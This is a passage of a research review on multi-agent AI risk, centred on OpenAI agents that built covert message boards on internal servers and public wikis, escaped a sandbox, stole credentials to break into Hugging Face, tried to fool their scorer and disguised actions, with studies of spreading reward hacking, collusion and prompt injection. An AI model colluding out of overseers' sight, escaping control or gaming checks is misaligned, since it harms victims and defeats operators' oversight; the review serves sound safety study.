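Defenders can use AI too, and they have the advantage of knowing their own systems. According to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Hugging Face credited its own detection of unusual behaviour with catching the July intrusion. KQED reports that the company shut the attack down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Perrigo reports that dozens of companies, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, formed an alliance later that month to develop open-source AI tools for defence.

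The most promising example is the use of AI to write mathematical proofs about software. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem had a project in which Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, which Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. In some cases Claude first had to repair bugs it found. Such proofs used to take experts years. For example, it took 20 person-years to prove that the core of one operating system, seL4, worked correctly.

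These proofs at least partly avoid the problem of shared blind spots. A separate program checks every logical step and rejects any proof with a gap, so people don't have to trust Claude or a second copy of Claude.

But a proof covers only the property someone chose to state. One of the results shows only that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. The July agents got into Hugging Face partly with stolen credentials, and even a flawless program will admit an intruder with a valid password. The 123 libraries are also a small fraction of the world's software.

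Defenders don't always have the same tools as attackers, either. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that safeguards on the leading commercial models hampered Hugging Face's defense. A model that refuses to discuss an attack may refuse even when the victim is asking. Agents in a developer's test with reduced safeguards don't face this problem.

### The interests of the companies that warn

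Some critics doubt the warnings because of who gives them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and Karpf observes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf also thinks that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic.

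In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) makes a related complaint about the press and other observers. Higgins thinks the panic over the July attack came from a willingness to accept the industry's own account of how powerful its agents are, and suggests that few other industries would get such trusting coverage.

Karpf's objection is a reason to check Anthropic's claims, but it doesn't show that a swarm is harmless, because a company can profit from a true warning. The objection matters most for claims that outsiders can't easily test, such as Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months, and much less for the July attack, which the victim reported and which investigators from METR and Redwood Research examined without payment from OpenAI. Companies can also profit from reassurance, and OpenAI had good reason to make the attack look small.

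The objection is strongest against Amodei's plan to embed evaluators in AI companies, as regulators do in some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose huge fines. Evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff for a fraction of the pay would eventually apply for jobs there. If the industry paid them enough to prevent this, they would depend on the companies they were judging. Karpf compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

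### What the critics ask for

The most common request is for ordinary security measures. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber agency CISA, says in Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that AI is "scaling existing weaknesses" more than creating entirely new dangers.

Kapoor and Narayanan want funding for research on controlling more capable agents, practical tools based on known methods, and changes inside companies to ensure staff use them. They expect an extra dollar spent on control to do more good than one spent on alignment.

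The critics also want companies to pay for the harm their agents do. Kapoor and Narayanan think policymakers should make this liability clear, and Karpf wants the Federal Trade Commission to enforce existing law more aggressively. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a nonprofit has already sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face attack.

According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of advanced AI, US courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not only by what is common. An AI company therefore couldn't count on escaping blame by showing that its competitors were just as careless. Published safety standards may also carry legal weight, even if they are voluntary.

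Liability works better for harms on the scale of the July attack than for a global catastrophe. No company could pay for 10 trillion dollars of damage, the level at which Bostrom and Cirkovic clearly count a disaster as global. Once the damage exceeds everything a company owns, any further damage costs the company nothing, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Governments would need to set rules that apply before the harm occurs, or require insurance.

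Finally, critics want more attention given to people who use agents to do harm, as attackers did in the autumn of 2026. Researchers who worry about swarms share this concern. Nguyen and colleagues report that OpenAI's own researchers told a security conference to expect attackers to deliberately deploy groups of agents soon. IAPS wants the US government to give critical infrastructure operators access to the most capable cyber models, and wants AI and cloud companies to work together to find and stop hostile agents. Wider access would help defenders, but every additional organisation that holds such a model is another place where someone could steal or misuse it.

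## Do agents coordinate against their operators without being told to?

Advocates and critics largely agree that in the summer of 2026, groups of OpenAI's agents cooperated in ways the company had not asked for and had tried to prevent, first on public wikis and then in the attack on Hugging Face. So agents do sometimes coordinate against their operator's wishes without being told to. It's much less clear why these agents did it, and whether they had any goal beyond passing their tests.

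### The message boards of May and June

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes one of the earliest known cases. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a protein database it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note asking for it on an internal server that supplied software to many agents. The next day, other agents began to find notes like this one, and over time they added their own. OpenAI had given the agents access to the server but hadn't intended them to use it to write to each other. By 26 May, some of them had used information from the notes to reach the internet.

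*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts on public websites by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most of the activity was on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German-language wiki. The agents' job was to answer questions by searching the web. OpenAI apparently meant them only to read web pages, but they found a way to post.

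The questions came in rounds, usually five to a task, and the time limits made sharing answers worthwhile. In one example, an agent had nearly 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes, but only 65 seconds for a later question. An answer that another agent had already left on the wiki would be very valuable with so little time.

The agents made their first successful post on DseWiki on 24 May, and at first they only listed useful links. On 16 June activity jumped, and they began to address each other directly, asking for answers and pooling results. They also shared ways around OpenAI's restrictions, and one agent reported success 14 minutes after another had posted a method. Some posed as the site's moderators. When the administrator started deleting their pages, one agent noticed and made a backup meant to last longer. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways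 to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 3,700 names that the agents gave themselves, though one agent could have used several names.

The posting stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a little activity in early July. Network addresses linked to OpenAI had first visited the wiki the day before, so Von Arx and colleagues infer that the company found the posts and intervened. The public learned of the incident only on 4 September, when the researchers published their findings and Reuters ran Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. According to the technology news site CTech, OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had used wikis as improvised message boards.

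Five days later, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that several groups of investigators had each found traces of the activity on more than ten other sites. One was a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had set up in 2008. The harm was small, although DseWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up, and Reuters described the behaviour as in some ways closer to spam than to hacking.

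The wiki evidence is unusually open because anyone can download the posts. But Von Arx and colleagues could see only what the agents wrote to each other, not their private reasoning. They also don't know whether the agents were being trained or tested.

### The July attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were probably a separate group from the wiki agents. The wiki agents had permission to use the web, whereas the July agents first had to escape a sandbox (Fortune, 2026).

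By then, OpenAI had already erased one message board by replacing the internal server that held it. The agents had used the server so heavily in early July that it crashed. OpenAI restarted its security tests on 7 July, and agents were communicating again less than a day after the first new runs began.

In their test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Late on 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these posted a request for ideas, which became the main message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, 53 agents posted nearly 1,200 messages within three hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

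About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the public one.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If the number was 20,000, about 6% of them used the board. Many of the others may never have found it, and some may have had tasks they could solve without help, so they did not necessarily refuse to use it.

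The agent that founded the board asked whether anyone had login details for Hugging Face, and on 10 July another agent found some that people had left exposed online. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read private data from Hugging Face's servers. After a second agent confirmed that this worked, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. According to OpenAI, agents eventually ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling a single program to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

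Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. By OpenAI's account, Hugging Face recognised two of the logins as ones it had already replaced, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI made its role public the next day (OpenAI, 2026). The evidence from both companies leaves little doubt that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack.

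About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to an AI classifier that Wijk and colleagues ran over all the records they had. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined.

The two figures are consistent if both use the same definition of taking part. Ninety per cent of 533 is 480, so between 480 and 533 of the attackers were established members of the board, and the remaining 170 to 220 or so must have been newer. The 90% figure is a better guide to how readily agents joined than 700 out of 1,200 (58%), because some of the 1,200 may have stopped running before the attack or arrived as it was ending. Some of the agents that joined may have taken part only briefly.

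### How outsiders investigated

The two METR researchers and their Redwood colleague had planned a single two-day visit to OpenAI but spent six days there over three visits. Their understanding of the incident changed a lot each time they returned.

At first, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which are records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. A check suggested that these covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and found the likely author of 99 of them in the transcripts. They learned only on this visit that some agents had successfully disguised their actions.

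They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The scope also excluded the May message boards and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Mowshowitz (2026) criticises OpenAI in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* for also keeping the wikis out of the investigation.

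OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the findings. It allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. They say they point out every omission that is important to their conclusions. One is background on how OpenAI trained the main model, which matters a lot for explaining why the agents cooperated.

GPT-5.6 Sol agents did much of the analysis, and instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the model lying, but they aren't confident that they would have. They found it too charitable in at least one case, where it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive. They also worry that it exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attacking agents were.

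These weaknesses most affect claims about motives and claims that something was rare or absent, which depend heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement. The messages and the damage to Hugging Face left records that don't depend on that judgement.

### How the July group behaved

Nobody had appointed the group's main coordinator, which sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. It focused mainly on fooling the scorer and played only a small part in the attack on Hugging Face, which other agents led. It appeared to lose interest in the attack altogether when the attack turned up no link to the test. Leadership thus varied by project, and no agent was in charge of everything.

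Agents also made rules for working together, which let them claim a job, ask others to pause, or veto a plan. In one case, the agent responsible for a shared file went silent and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It announced a countdown, waited for objections, and then restored the file. The owner later thanked it. Other attempts went badly. In one, an agent gave others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and went ahead when none did.

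After an agent accidentally posed as another on 13 July, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had written them. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures. Agents that found the board after 13 July picked up the practice from the earlier ones, and it continued after the agents that started it were gone.

Many of the agents that sacrificed their own runs for the others had little to lose, which makes the sacrifices weaker evidence of devotion. These agents believed they had already seen the answer to their task in a way that would disqualify them. One agent, which still had a very large budget, reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" before agreeing to an experiment that would end its run. A second agent promised to do something similar, tried to put it off for two hours, and appears to have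 given in after another agent pressed it to keep its promise.

Agents whose own results were still at risk could be more careful. One came up with a way to learn about the scorer and persuaded others to try it. Minutes before submitting its own task, it dropped its version of the experiment because the risk to its result was too high.

Still, self-interest doesn't explain everything the agents did. They routinely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and they rarely traded favours explicitly. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

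Very few agents held back from the attack, and their scruples rarely changed what the group did. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another kept using stolen access but avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher asking for access to private data, because it would be manipulative, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed.

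No agent warned a person, and a search of all the transcripts found only between three and six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as though the other agents were the proper authority. The lack of any report may be the most worrying observation for an operator, because a large group gives many agents the chance to report a problem.

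### Were the agents after answers or the scorer?

OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the attack as cheating in which agents looked for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could give more than one reason.

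| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The first two reasons are almost equally common, so the table alone doesn't show which mattered more. When the classifier had to assign each agent one main motive, it assigned the scorer to about 60% and solutions or other agents' records to about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

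The order of events is better evidence, and it strongly favours the investigators' reading, at least for the agents that led the effort. Within hours of the main board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. They were reluctant to use this method because they thought a scorer would read their records and fail them for getting the answer the wrong way. An agent that only needed the answer would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face two days later.

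The agents broke into a real company partly to learn about this check, but OpenAI wasn't running one. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

Some evidence still supports OpenAI's reading. Agents did download private data from a closely related test, and some probably hoped to find solutions in it. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models tried to deceive the scorer. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score, but the accounts differ on what the agents thought was preventing them from getting one.

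The difference matters because stealing answers exploits only one test, while an agent that studies how its work will be judged is learning something it could use against other kinds of oversight. The investigators found only weak and rare signs of agents reasoning about how to avoid detection by people, but the agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks.

### Had training taught them to cooperate?

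OpenAI had trained the July agents to cooperate, although it had not told them to. Its leading models learn to share work with other agents through an official tool, and it had trained the main July model specifically to be persistent and to collaborate. The agents did not have the tool during the test, but OpenAI believes the habit carried over and made them more likely to think of improvising a message board.

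OpenAI's review of past training supports this. In rare cases, models had communicated through improvised channels even when the official tool was switched off, and training had rewarded the result. In one of the training runs behind the main July model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious kinds, such as passing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. Cheating also became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

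A learned habit would explain why the agents joined so quickly, why they took assignments from strangers, and why a new board appeared so soon after OpenAI wiped the old one. OpenAI notes that the July agents had received training while the first board existed.

The transcript of the agent that founded the main July board, however, suggests that it came up with the idea on its own. It noticed traces of other agents on the server, found that it could create entries there, and only hours later realised that it could use them to ask for help. It did not know that other agents had set up a board earlier that day. Training could still have made the idea more likely, even if the agent reasoned its way to it.

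The names of messages on the main July board all began with "zz", and Mowshowitz thinks the wiki incident explains why. One of the wiki agents had started a page's name with "ZZZ" so that the page would last longer while the administrator deleted pages in alphabetical order. If the July agents got the habit from there, training probably carried it from one group to the other. Wijk and colleagues suggest a more ordinary origin, which is that the prefix put messages first in the server's listing and the founder may have copied it from an unrelated name it had seen there. Both explanations fit, and coincidence is quite possible with such a short prefix.

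The programmer Simon Willison raises a similar question about the wikis, asking how so many agents ended up on one obscure site. Perhaps training rewarded agents that happened to use it, so later ones started out knowing something about where to look. Willison would like OpenAI to confirm whether this happened.

The best test would be to put a similar model without the collaboration training into the same environment. If it also built a message board, the training would matter less than it appears to. Outsiders can't easily do this, because OpenAI locked the main model away after the attack and the investigators could never query it.

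Wijk and colleagues mention in a footnote that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' models, though they give no details. If so, OpenAI's training can't fully explain the behavior. Other developers train their models in similar ways, so it may be common.

### How much did impossible tasks and weak security matter?

Impossible tasks pushed the July agents towards the board. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's own testing. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work, although this may partly be because they had more time to find it.

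An impossible task gives an agent a reason to look for a way to cheat, but it doesn't explain why agents spent so much effort on other agents' problems. Agents can also collude when their tasks are possible. The wiki agents were doing ordinary web searches, and although some of their time limits were very tight, nothing in their posts suggests that most of the questions had no answer. Mowshowitz thinks the wiki incident matters partly because it shows agents can collude while working on something completely harmless.

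OpenAI calls the July attack an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events. The attack may well have been rare, but agents had colluded repeatedly before it, building message boards on OpenAI's server in May and on public wikis in May and June. Several OpenAI researchers also told the investigators that the models involved had tended to set up improvised boards since at least May.

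Weak security gave the agents their opportunity, but it doesn't explain what they chose to do with it. Many critics blame the whole episode on weak security, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI, however, concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

The agents' behaviour also depended heavily on their setup. After the attack, OpenAI tested how often a model tried to break into systems outside its task. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers use. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself, but they suggest that the July behaviour was far from inevitable.

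However, a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a large group. Suppose 1 agent in 100 would try to break into an outside system, and better instructions cut this to 1 in 10,000. If 20,000 agents ran independently, the chance that at least one tried would still be about 86%. In July, hundreds of agents followed once a few had shown that the attack worked.

I think the evidence points to training as the main explanation for the cooperation itself, because it is the only one of these factors that would make agents inclined to help each other.

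### Did the agents want anything beyond the test?

The agents acted against OpenAI's wishes, and many of them knew it, so a misunderstanding can't explain their collusion. Their instructions in July limited them to the specified weakness, and the agents discussed this restriction at length. In the transcripts they sampled, the investigators found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was a legitimate part of its task.

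Agents can act against an operator's wishes without wanting to harm the operator or escape its control. Most of what the July agents did can be traced to their efforts to score well. The main organiser was interested in Hugging Face only while it might help with the test. When Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out, one told the others that a stolen login no longer worked, and another decided to wait in case the service recovered. Neither response looks like part of a larger plan to take over computers.

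Other observations are harder to interpret. Two-thirds of the agents in the sample of 100 were interested in infrastructure or login details in general, and some talked about making the whole group more capable. On the wikis, some agents set up signals to find out when OpenAI would shut them down. All of this could help an agent pass its test, but an agent with larger ambitions would also do it, so these cases don't show which motive the agents had.

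The most relevant events may be those outsiders know least about. On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents gained extensive control over part of OpenAI's own research systems. In a separate test run that day, agents from a different model regained administrator access using material earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI describes in detail what these agents did, but says much less about why. Wijk and colleagues could not examine this episode and did not investigate whether the agents would have been willing to cause more serious harm.

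Researchers could help answer this question by giving a group of agents solvable tasks, a way to communicate, and access to extra computers that would be useless for those tasks. If the agents ignored the computers, that would suggest that they had no aims beyond the test. If they worked together to seize and keep the computers, that would be much stronger evidence than the events of 2026 that a group of agents might continue operating outside its operator's control.

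## Do agents that behave well alone fail in groups?

Some agents that behave well alone do fail in groups. In one large set of experiments, a model that rarely cheated when it worked alone cheated almost every time after it saw a teammate get away with it. But some results that look like group failures occur simply because more agents have more chances to make a mistake.

If an agent cheats 7% of the time, there is about a 69% chance that at least one of sixteen such agents working in isolation will cheat, even with no group effect. The group matters if contact with other agents changes the 7% rate, or if actions that are harmless individually cause damage together.

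People often merge three findings that need different comparisons and different fixes.

| Finding | What goes wrong | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cooperate in unwanted ways | Agents copy or help each other in breaking rules | The same agents with no view of each other's work |
| Errors accumulate along a chain | Each agent passes on a slightly damaged version of what it received | One agent doing every step itself |
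| Hostile input spreads | A hijacked agent passes the problem to others | The same agents with the links between them cut |

### Copying a teammate's cheat

The best evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Most ran on the model gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions were not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

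When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 and gave them a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

To test whether the example caused the cheating, Vaid also planted cheats in the record and varied how many there were.

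| Model | Cheated with no cheat in view | With one accepted cheat | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% is surprisingly high compared with the 7% for lone agents. Vaid traced a similar jump in an earlier experiment to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. So the first cheats came from the wording rather than from being in a team.

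The copying that followed is a group effect, but most of it seems to come from seeing a method that worked and won approval, whoever found it. When an accepted cheat appeared in the record as a teammate's work, all 84 agents copied it. When the same cheat appeared as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 did. An agent that works alone and rarely cheats will rarely have such an example, but in a team of 16, one cheater can provide it to the other 15.

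Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped more if they came early. When one of six teammates cheated and its code had no verdict yet, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

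Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted a single cheater in each network. Where honest agents stayed silent, 11% of agents cheated in the next round and 30% did three rounds later. Copying doesn't explain all of the cheating, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing honest teammates fail and nobody cheat. The cheating stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

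Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. The study's main weakness is that it used only one kind of task, an artificial one that an honest agent could not pass. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

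Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind swarm whose agents began cheating on their own, despite instructions not to. The 100 agents, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematical problems and had properly solved 37 after about an hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the swarm had used it to get false solutions accepted for the other 34.

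Only 14 agents cheated. Nine used the flaw without much hesitation and might well have done so alone. The other five held back at first but gave in when cheating peers kept beating them to the remaining problems, so they are the clearest sign of a group effect. Another 62 agents never noticed what was happening. The remaining 24 refused to cheat and protested, so most of the agents that knew about the flaw objected to it. They filed bug reports and complained publicly, but nobody was monitoring the reports and the agents couldn't remove a false proof. In July, by contrast, none of OpenAI's agents warned a person.

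The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes the paper as a case study rather than a benchmark. One run can't show how many of the 14 agents that cheated would have done so alone.

There is also some evidence of agents ignoring their peers. *The Troy Moment* (2026) gave models impossible tasks, sometimes along with information about what other agents had done. Under strict instructions, this information never led one model, Sol, to make or even consider a forbidden edit. Some conditions had seven or fewer episodes, so this is only a hint that clear instructions help.

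### Collusion and conflict

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a series of experiments on groups of Claude agents. In one, three to eight agents with the same costs sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

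Even without a communication channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices aren't enough to prove it. Sellers with identical costs would also end up at the same price if they competed as hard as possible, whereas collusion would keep the price well above cost. The agreement on price floors is much better evidence of collusion.

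In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. Over the next four hours, copies of every model tested came to treat each other as opponents and began to sabotage each other, for instance by disabling accounts. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or didn't end.

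A single agent with any one of these instructions would have had no other agent to fight, so the damage came from the interaction. It also came from the contradictory instructions, which an operator could have noticed and corrected. The newest models usually worked this out themselves, although some locked the others out before they stopped fighting.

### Errors along a chain and facts that get lost

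Hammond and colleagues report a simple experiment in which GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, repeatedly rewrote an article. About 96% of answers to questions about the article were correct at the start, but fewer than 60% were correct after eight rewrites.

That works out to a loss of about 6% of the remaining correct answers per round. Newer models probably lose less. At 1% per round, the same decline would take about 47 rewrites.

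One agent that rewrote its own text eight times could do the same damage, so this is not a group effect. Groups matter here only because passing work between agents creates more occasions for rewriting. The obvious fix is to let every agent read the original.

Groups can also fail to use what their members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts given to all four agents favoured the wrong option, and the facts favouring the right one were split among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. In groups running on Mythos 5, a majority chose the right option in about 85% of cases, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models.

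Four agents voting at random would produce a majority for the right option about 31% of the time, so discussion helped most of these groups little or not at all. The agents in each group had all the information they needed between them, so this is a real failure of the group. People in similar experiments fail in much the same way, because they also tend to talk about what everyone already knows. In practice, it is better to give one capable agent all the information whenever possible.

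Copies of a model also tend to make the same choice at the same moment. When 30 agents started work on a game together, 18 of them gave their part of the project the same name. That was harmless, but the same tendency caused trouble when agents had to share a system with limited capacity. Each tried to get its jobs accepted by checking for a free slot up to 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

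The dinner-booking agents that accidentally bring down a restaurant site would fail in this way. Each agent can behave as it would alone, and a single agent checking the site that often might be only a nuisance. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, but adds that its success depends on how inclined the model is to cooperate.

### Hostile input that spreads

In a group, an agent hijacked by prompt injection may pass the hostile text on to agents that the attacker couldn't reach directly. The first hijacking exploits a weakness that the agent also has when it works alone, so only the spread is a group failure.

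*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) summarises a test on a system of six agents. Defences at the boundaries between agents, such as checking where a message came from, reduced the success rate of hostile instructions from 31.2% to 4.2%.

How much this helps depends on how many others each agent contacts. If each hijacked agent contacts ten new agents and these rates apply to every contact, then at 31.2% it hijacks about three of them on average, and the outbreak grows. At 4.2%, it hijacks fewer than one on average, and the outbreak dies out. An outbreak could still grow at the lower rate if each agent contacted more than about 24 others. These figures come from one small system, so they illustrate the threshold but don't predict what a large network would do.

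Agents can also mislead each other without hijacking anything. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which agents acting for businesses were able to manipulate agents acting for customers. Anthropic tested how well an agent copes when one of its four sources lies. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 continued to choose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The test measured one agent's judgement, not a group's behaviour, but a group whose members believe whatever they hear will be easier to mislead.

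### Harmful requests divided among agents

Dividing up a task can remove a safeguard that works in a single agent. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether systems of agents would carry out a user's harmful requests. They compared 13 designs on browser, desktop and coding tasks. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did most of the work on these tasks. In the designs below, a coordinator assigns jobs and the agents have no shared memory.

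| Design | Harmful browser tasks completed | Harmful coding tasks completed | Harmful desktop tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| Coordinator and one worker, one step at a time | 3% | 25% | 2% |
| Coordinator and two specialists | 38% | 26% | 5% |
| Coordinator and four specialists | 31% | 18% | 9% |

The browser result is a clear group effect. With the same model and tasks, a lone agent refused 75% of the harmful requests at the planning stage, while the system with two specialists refused 40%. Each specialist sees only its own part of the job, which may look harmless.

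Some designs did better than the lone agent, though the gap between 3% and 10% is only seven tasks out of a hundred and could be partly luck. The desktop figures are even weaker evidence, because the difference between 5% and 9% is only two of the 44 harmful tasks, and these systems could hardly do ordinary desktop work either.

No design was best in every setting. Checking each step went with the lowest rate of harm in the browser and one of the highest in coding. A company therefore can't assume that a design that was safe in one setting will be safe in its own. Hagag and colleagues also ran some tests on five other models, including GPT-5.4, and found that the size and direction of the effects depended on the model.

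These experiments involve misuse, because a person asked for the harm. They are still relevant to well-behaved agents, because the agent that refused and the agents that complied used the same model.

### Simulated towns

The most vivid claims about groups come from simulated societies. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents into each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The study was done for Emergence AI, a company that builds agents for businesses. The agents could work, talk, vote and make laws. They could also steal, punch each other and set fire to buildings, though the rules forbade all three.

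Four of the towns ran on a single model each. In the Claude Sonnet 4.6 town, everyone survived and nobody committed a crime. In the Grok 4.1 Fast town, extreme violence broke out and all ten agents were dead within four days. The fifth town mixed four models, so one can compare how each model behaved around different agents.

| Model | Share of actions that broke the rules in its own town | Share in the mixed town |
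|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it, and warn that a model that is safe in isolation may become unsafe in a group with other models. But the increase in violations for Claude in mixed groups amounts to three in 8,168 actions. The change for Grok was much larger and in the opposite direction, since Grok agents behaved far better among other models than among copies of themselves. No agent in the study lived alone, so it compares single-model groups with mixed ones.

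It also reports only one run per town. Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town, ran it many times with ten Grok agents, and found that the results varied widely by chance. Five runs under the same rules produced 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes, so a single run can be misleading.

In the study that included those runs, one agent, Anchor, committed 827 of the 917 crimes. Its profile had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations, so most of the crime came from one agent roughly following them. The profile wasn't the whole cause, though, because Anchor committed only 3 of 237 violations in the original mixed town, where it ran on Gemini.

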